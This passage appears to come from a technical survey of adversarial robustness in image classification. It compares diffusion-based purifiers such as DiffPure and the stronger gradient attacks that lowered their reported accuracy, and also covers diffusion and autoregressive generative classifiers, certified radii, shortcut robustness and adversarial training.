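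Under attack with exact gradients, a purifier with the continuous kind of diffusion model that DiffPure uses kept 42.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and one with an older, discrete kind kept 35.3%. DiffAttack, an earlier attack that also backpropagates through the whole defence but adds a second objective, had left them with 61.6% and 67.7% under the same checking procedure, which made the discrete purifier look stronger. *ADBM* (2024) had already used full gradients against DiffPure with a larger classifier and found 45.8% accuracy, down from the 71.3% that Nie and colleagues reported for it.

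### When averaging weakens the attack

DiffPure gives a different output each time it processes the same image. Attackers of such defences usually purify the image several times, compute a gradient for each result and follow the average. Wang, Fu and colleagues argue in *DiffHammer* (2024) that following this average can make the attack less effective.

Suppose darkening a certain region leads to a wrong label under half of the possible noise patterns, and brightening it does so under the other half. The average gradient is close to zero, so the attack makes no progress. An attacker who always darkened the region would succeed half the time.

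Their attack looks for the largest group of purifications that one perturbation could fool together. It alternates between two steps:

1. Estimate, for each of ten purifications, the probability that it belongs to this group.
2. Weight the ten gradients by these probabilities and update the image.

Backpropagating through ten purifications would be slow, so Wang and colleagues compute each gradient only as far back as the purified image, add up the weighted gradients, and send the total back through a single representative purification. This cuts the time by a factor of about ten and weakens the attack only slightly. BPDA omits that last pass, and omitting it from their attack raised DiffPure's accuracy by 27 points.

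On CIFAR-10, DiffPure kept 52.7% accuracy against the attack with ordinary averaging and 42.5% against the new attack. The new attack needs only 10 to 30 updates to get close to its best result.

The table shows the results for DiffPure on CIFAR-10 at an L-infinity limit of 8/255, with either a 28-layer WideResNet or a larger 70-layer one as the classifier.

| Test | How the attacker got the gradient | Smaller classifier | Larger classifier |
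|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues, 2022 | Adjoint method | 70.6% | 71.3% |
| Lee and Kim, 2023 | Shortened denoising | 46.8% | 51.1% |
| *ADBM*, 2024 | Full gradient | – | 45.8% |
| Wang and colleagues, 2024 | Weighted over ten purifications | – | 42.5% |
| *MEFA*, 2026 | Exact gradient | 42.8% | – |

The last three figures are within about three points of each other, although the attacks differ. This suggests that DiffPure's accuracy on a single submission is not far below 43%, though a stronger attack could lower it. The figures are also close to the 39.9% that Nie and colleagues found without randomness, so much of the apparent benefit of randomness came from testing with weak attacks.

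### Submitting the same image again

As with deep Bayes, the defence's randomness lets an attacker submit the same image repeatedly until it gets through. This matters when one success is enough, such as at a login check.

Wang and colleagues found that DiffPure classified 46% of attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly on some attempts and incorrectly on others. It classified only 22.7% correctly on all ten attempts. Some of these failures are unrelated to the attack, because DiffPure also mislabels clean images at random. Its accuracy on clean images averaged 91%, but it classified only 77% of them correctly on all ten attempts.

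In the *MEFA* tests, removing the randomness by purifying each image 50 times and combining the predictions did not make the defence more robust. Compared with a single purification, this raised clean accuracy from 89.0% to 93.3% but lowered accuracy under attack from 45.7% to 42.8%.

*DiffBreak* (2025) reports that a majority vote over several purified copies restores some robustness, but it defeats the vote too, using a perturbation adapted from a method for attacking watermarks in deepfakes. It also challenges the usual explanation for these defences, that diffusion models move attacked images back to the surface of natural images. According to its theoretical analysis, a gradient-based attack in effect targets the diffusion model instead of the classifier, and makes that model produce images from a distribution that suits the attacker.

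### Purifiers from 2026

Newer purifiers have higher reported accuracy, but those figures need the same scrutiny. *PurSAMERE* (2026) again uses reconstruction error. It changes the input to minimise a diffusion-type model's average error in reconstructing it, and favours inputs around which that error also stays low. It reports 69.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, but under the BPDA attack. DiffPure kept 81.5% accuracy under BPDA but only 46.8% under an attack with better gradients.

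*AMRM-Pure* (Dou, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses a model that hides some patches of an image and reconstructs them from the visible ones. Dou and colleagues found that perturbations too small for people to notice badly degrade these reconstructions. The model normally fills in a hidden patch using similar patches elsewhere, but on an attacked image it relies on distant and unrelated ones. Their defence adjusts the input to undo this shift before classification. They report the best results so far on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and ImageNet.

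Both defences optimise the input before classifying it, so an attacker again has to differentiate through a loop. With DiffPure, the quality of that gradient changed the result by almost 30 points. Until someone attacks the new purifiers with exact gradients, the 42.8% and 35.3% from *MEFA* are better evidence of how robust diffusion purification is.

### Classifying by the error in the predicted noise

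A diffusion model can also take over the role of the VAEs in ABS. It needs to accept a class label as an extra input, as many image generators do. To classify an image x, the defender adds noise to it, asks the network to predict that noise under each label in turn, and picks the label that gives the smallest error:

$$\hat y = \arg\min_y \; \mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\Big[\lVert \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, y) - \epsilon\rVert_2^2\Big]$$

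Here ε_θ is the network's prediction, and the average runs over many noise levels t and random noise samples ε. If the picture shows a cat, the label "cat" should help the network identify which parts of x_t are noise.

Predicting the noise amounts to reconstructing the image. Removing the predicted noise from x_t gives an estimate x̂ of the clean image, and rearranging the noising formula shows that

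$$\lVert \hat x - x\rVert_2^2 = \frac{1-\bar\alpha_t}{\bar\alpha_t}\,\lVert \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,y) - \epsilon\rVert_2^2$$

The diffusion classifier therefore compares reconstruction errors, as ABS does, but at many levels of noise and without a search.

It also approximates the same quantity as ABS, the evidence lower bound. A diffusion model resembles a VAE with a long series of codes, in which the noisy images are the codes and the fixed noising process is the encoder. The bound compares the true and the learned version of each denoising step. Both are Gaussians with the same spread, so their KL divergence depends only on the squared distance between their means, which is a multiple of the squared noise error. Adding up the steps gives

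$$\log p(x|y) \;\ge\; C - \sum_t w_t\, \mathbb{E}_\epsilon\Big[\lVert \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,y) - \epsilon\rVert_2^2\Big]$$

where the constant C and the weights w_t don't depend on the class. In practice the classifier usually weights all noise levels equally, so its score is a reweighted version of the bound.

ABS did badly on photographs partly because each VAE separately learned to reproduce backgrounds. A diffusion classifier uses one network for all classes, so much of the error on grass or sky should be the same under every label and cancel when the labels are compared. The background problem seems much smaller as a result. In the 2025 paper on autoregressive classifiers, Chen and colleagues measured 90.3% accuracy for a diffusion classifier on photographs from 100 ImageNet classes.

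### Diffusion classifiers against an attacker

*Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model* (2023) proposed the diffusion classifier as a defence. Before classifying an input, the method adjusts it to make it more likely under the diffusion model. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, list the paper among studies that found generative classifiers to be more robust to attacks.

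Wang and colleagues tested the adjustment step in front of an ordinary classifier. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack at 8/255 was 16.2%, and 8.0% when the attacker had ten attempts. Any substantial robustness in the complete method would therefore have to come from the diffusion classifier, which they did not test.

*Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers* (2024) derives guaranteed radii, which ABS could provide only if its searches were perfect. Noise helps because an average over Gaussian noise cannot change abruptly. If a score always lies between 0 and 1, its average over noise with standard deviation σ changes by at most 1/(σ√(2π)) per unit of L2 distance. With σ = 0.25, this limit is about 1.6. If the winning class averages 0.9 and the runner-up 0.1, their gap of 0.8 can shrink by at most 3.2 per unit, so no change with an L2 norm below 0.25 can alter the label. A program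 can only estimate these averages from a limited number of noise samples, so in practice the certificate needs many samples and holds with high probability.

### The cost of comparing every class

The diffusion classifier runs its network once for every pair of class and noise sample. Chen and colleagues measured the computation in billions of arithmetic operations per image. With 25 noise samples for each of 100 classes, one image needs 2,500 runs. A more accurate version uses those runs to choose the five best classes, then tests each with 250 samples.

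The table gives the results for 100 classes of ImageNet. ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 are ordinary classifiers. The last two columns show accuracy on two collections of unusual images.

| Classifier | Billions of operations | Accuracy | Sketches | Hard photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 4.1 | 91.9% | 45.5% | 2.0% |
| ViT-B/16 | 16.9 | 94.2% | 52.0% | 21.7% |
| Diffusion, 25 samples | 286,288 | 86.3% | 51.6% | 13.7% |
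| Diffusion, two stages | 415,056 | 90.3% | 53.7% | 16.2% |
| Autoregressive, basic | 14,105 | 83.3% | 36.0% | 10.3% |
| Autoregressive, improved | 4,649 | 89.3% | 34.0% | 10.0% |

The two-stage diffusion classifier needs about 100,000 times as much computation as ResNet-50 and is slightly less accurate. With all 1,000 ImageNet classes, its first stage would take ten times as long. An attacker needs a similar amount of computation for every gradient, which also makes thorough testing slow. Dou and colleagues mention a 2025 design that needs less computation, in which the diffusion model turns the input into one of a set of easily distinguished label images. This design avoids comparing noise errors and is also reported to be more robust.

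### An autoregressive classifier

The autoregressive classifier of Chen and colleagues reduces the cost in a different way. An autoregressive model predicts each part of an image from the parts before it, like the PixelCNN in PixelDefend, so it can compute a likelihood in a single pass. Theirs does not work on pixels. An encoder first turns the image into a series of grids r₁ to r_K, from coarse to fine, whose entries, called tokens, come from a fixed list. The likelihood of an image under class y is then

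$$p(x|y) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} p(r_k \mid r_1, \dots, r_{k-1}, y)$$

The basic version calculates this for every class and picks the highest. Chen and colleagues made three improvements:

- Coarse grids are often enough to rule out most classes, such as a hen when the picture shows a fish. The first five grids contain only 55 of the 680 tokens. The classifier uses the first six to choose ten candidates, and then all the grids to choose three.
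- For the last three candidates, it averages the likelihood over several slightly disturbed versions of the encoded image.
- Extra training raises the likelihood of each image under its correct label and lowers it under a wrong one. This puts back class information that ordinary likelihood training neglects, the problem Fetaya and colleagues had identified.

The result needs 89 times less computation than the two-stage diffusion classifier but is one point less accurate. It still needs over 1,000 times as much as ResNet-50.

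Chen and colleagues made the second improvement because adding a small amount of noise to an image's encoding changed 69% of its tokens, although the decoded picture looked almost the same. The likelihood also changed noticeably. A perturbation chosen by an attacker could probably do much more than this random noise. The encoder also rounds to a fixed list of tokens, which would mask gradients, so a fair test would need an attack such as BPDA. Chen and colleagues compared robustness on unusual images, without an attacker.

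Modelling each class separately also allows models trained on different classes to be combined without further training. Chen and colleagues trained one model on five ImageNet classes and another on five more, and the combination classified 77% of images from all ten classes correctly. An ordinary classifier trained on the first five classes and then on the other five got every image from the first group wrong.

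### Robustness to shifted data

Some of the strongest results for modern generative classifiers are on shifted data, meaning test images that differ systematically from the training images, such as images from a new hospital's microscope or drawings in place of photographs. These images weren't chosen using the gradients of the classifier under test, so success on them doesn't show that the classifier can resist an attacker. Li and colleagues cite earlier findings that robustness to attacks doesn't carry over to shifted data either.

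The hard photographs in the table come from ImageNet-A, a collection often described as "natural adversarial examples". This term can mislead, because they are unaltered photographs that ordinary classifiers tend to get wrong.

Shortcuts are features that usually accompany a class without defining it. In CelebA, for example, few of the blond people are men, so a network trained to recognise blond hair may learn to rely on gender. Li and colleagues studied this problem by training diffusion classifiers on four image datasets and an autoregressive classifier on CivilComments, a collection of online comments. The table gives accuracy on the group, or on data from the new source, where shortcuts fail.

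| Dataset | Ordinary training | Best of three methods against shortcuts | Generative classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 32.2% | 32.9% | 79.4% |
| CelebA, hair colour | 50.5% | 68.9% | 69.4% |
| Tissue slides from a new hospital | 78.3% | 78.3% | 90.8% |
| Satellite images | 27.5% | 31.8% | 35.8% |
| CivilComments | 53.3% | 58.1% | 61.4% |

Their explanation starts from the training objective. Once an ordinary classifier can label most training images using a shortcut, its loss on them is almost zero, so further training does little to teach it other features. A generative classifier has to model the whole image, including the features that define the class. Modelling everything made VAE classifiers inaccurate on photographs with complicated backgrounds, but here it keeps the classifier from relying on the background alone. Generative classifiers are sometimes less accurate on ordinary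 test data. On ordinary test comments from CivilComments, the generative classifier was right 80% of the time, compared with 91% for ordinary training.

Chen and colleagues found that the advantage depends on the type of generator. The diffusion classifier did better on sketches than most of the ordinary networks they tried, but the autoregressive one did worse than all of them. They suspect that the benefit comes from training on noisy images and not from generative classification itself, so diffusion models may be a special case.

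### Compared with adversarial training

Lee and Kim compared diffusion purifiers with adversarially trained networks under projected gradient descent attacks with the same limits. Their own purifier adds and removes noise eight times, using small amounts first and larger ones later, and combines ten runs. The CIFAR-10 figures are for the larger classifier, and the ImageNet figures are for a ResNet-50.

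| Defence | CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best adversarial training | 70.0% | 89.6% | 39.1% |
| DiffPure | 51.1% | 83.0% | 38.7% |
| Lee and Kim's purifier | 56.9% | 83.8% | 42.2% |

In figures from 2023, adversarial training was clearly ahead on CIFAR-10, and its best network kept 66.6% accuracy under AutoAttack. Attacks from 2024 and 2026 have since lowered DiffPure's accuracy further, so the gap at 8/255 is now at least 20 points, even if adversarial training has not improved.

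On ImageNet, the purifiers appeared to match or beat adversarial training, but the attack on them used only 20 updates, compared with 200 on CIFAR-10. Wang and colleagues later tested DiffPure on ten easily recognised ImageNet classes at the same limit of 4/255. It kept 54.3% accuracy under projected gradient descent and 38.4% under their own attack. Distinguishing all the ImageNet classes is much harder, so a stronger attack would probably reduce DiffPure's accuracy on the full dataset to well below 38.7%.

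Combining diffusion purification with adversarial training does not help either, although Nie and colleagues had reported that it did. When Lee and Kim put a diffusion purifier in front of an adversarially trained network, accuracy under attack fell from 69.0% to 58.2% with 100 steps of noise and to 53.0% with 200. Wang and colleagues found the same for most combinations they tried. An adversarially trained network already resists small perturbations, so the purifier mainly adds its own errors and randomness.

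Generative models help adversarial training more when they supply training data. Robust networks need many more training images than ordinary networks do, and a generator can produce them without limit. In 2021, Gowal and colleagues added generated images to the training set and found that diffusion models produced the most useful ones. Their network was the strongest adversarially trained classifier of its size in the CIFAR-10 comparisons by Nie and colleagues and by Lee and Kim. Dou and colleagues cite two other studies, from 2021 and 2023, that used diffusion models to enlarge the training set. The generator is not needed after training, so the classifier labels an image in a single pass and has no search or denoising loop that could hide its gradients.
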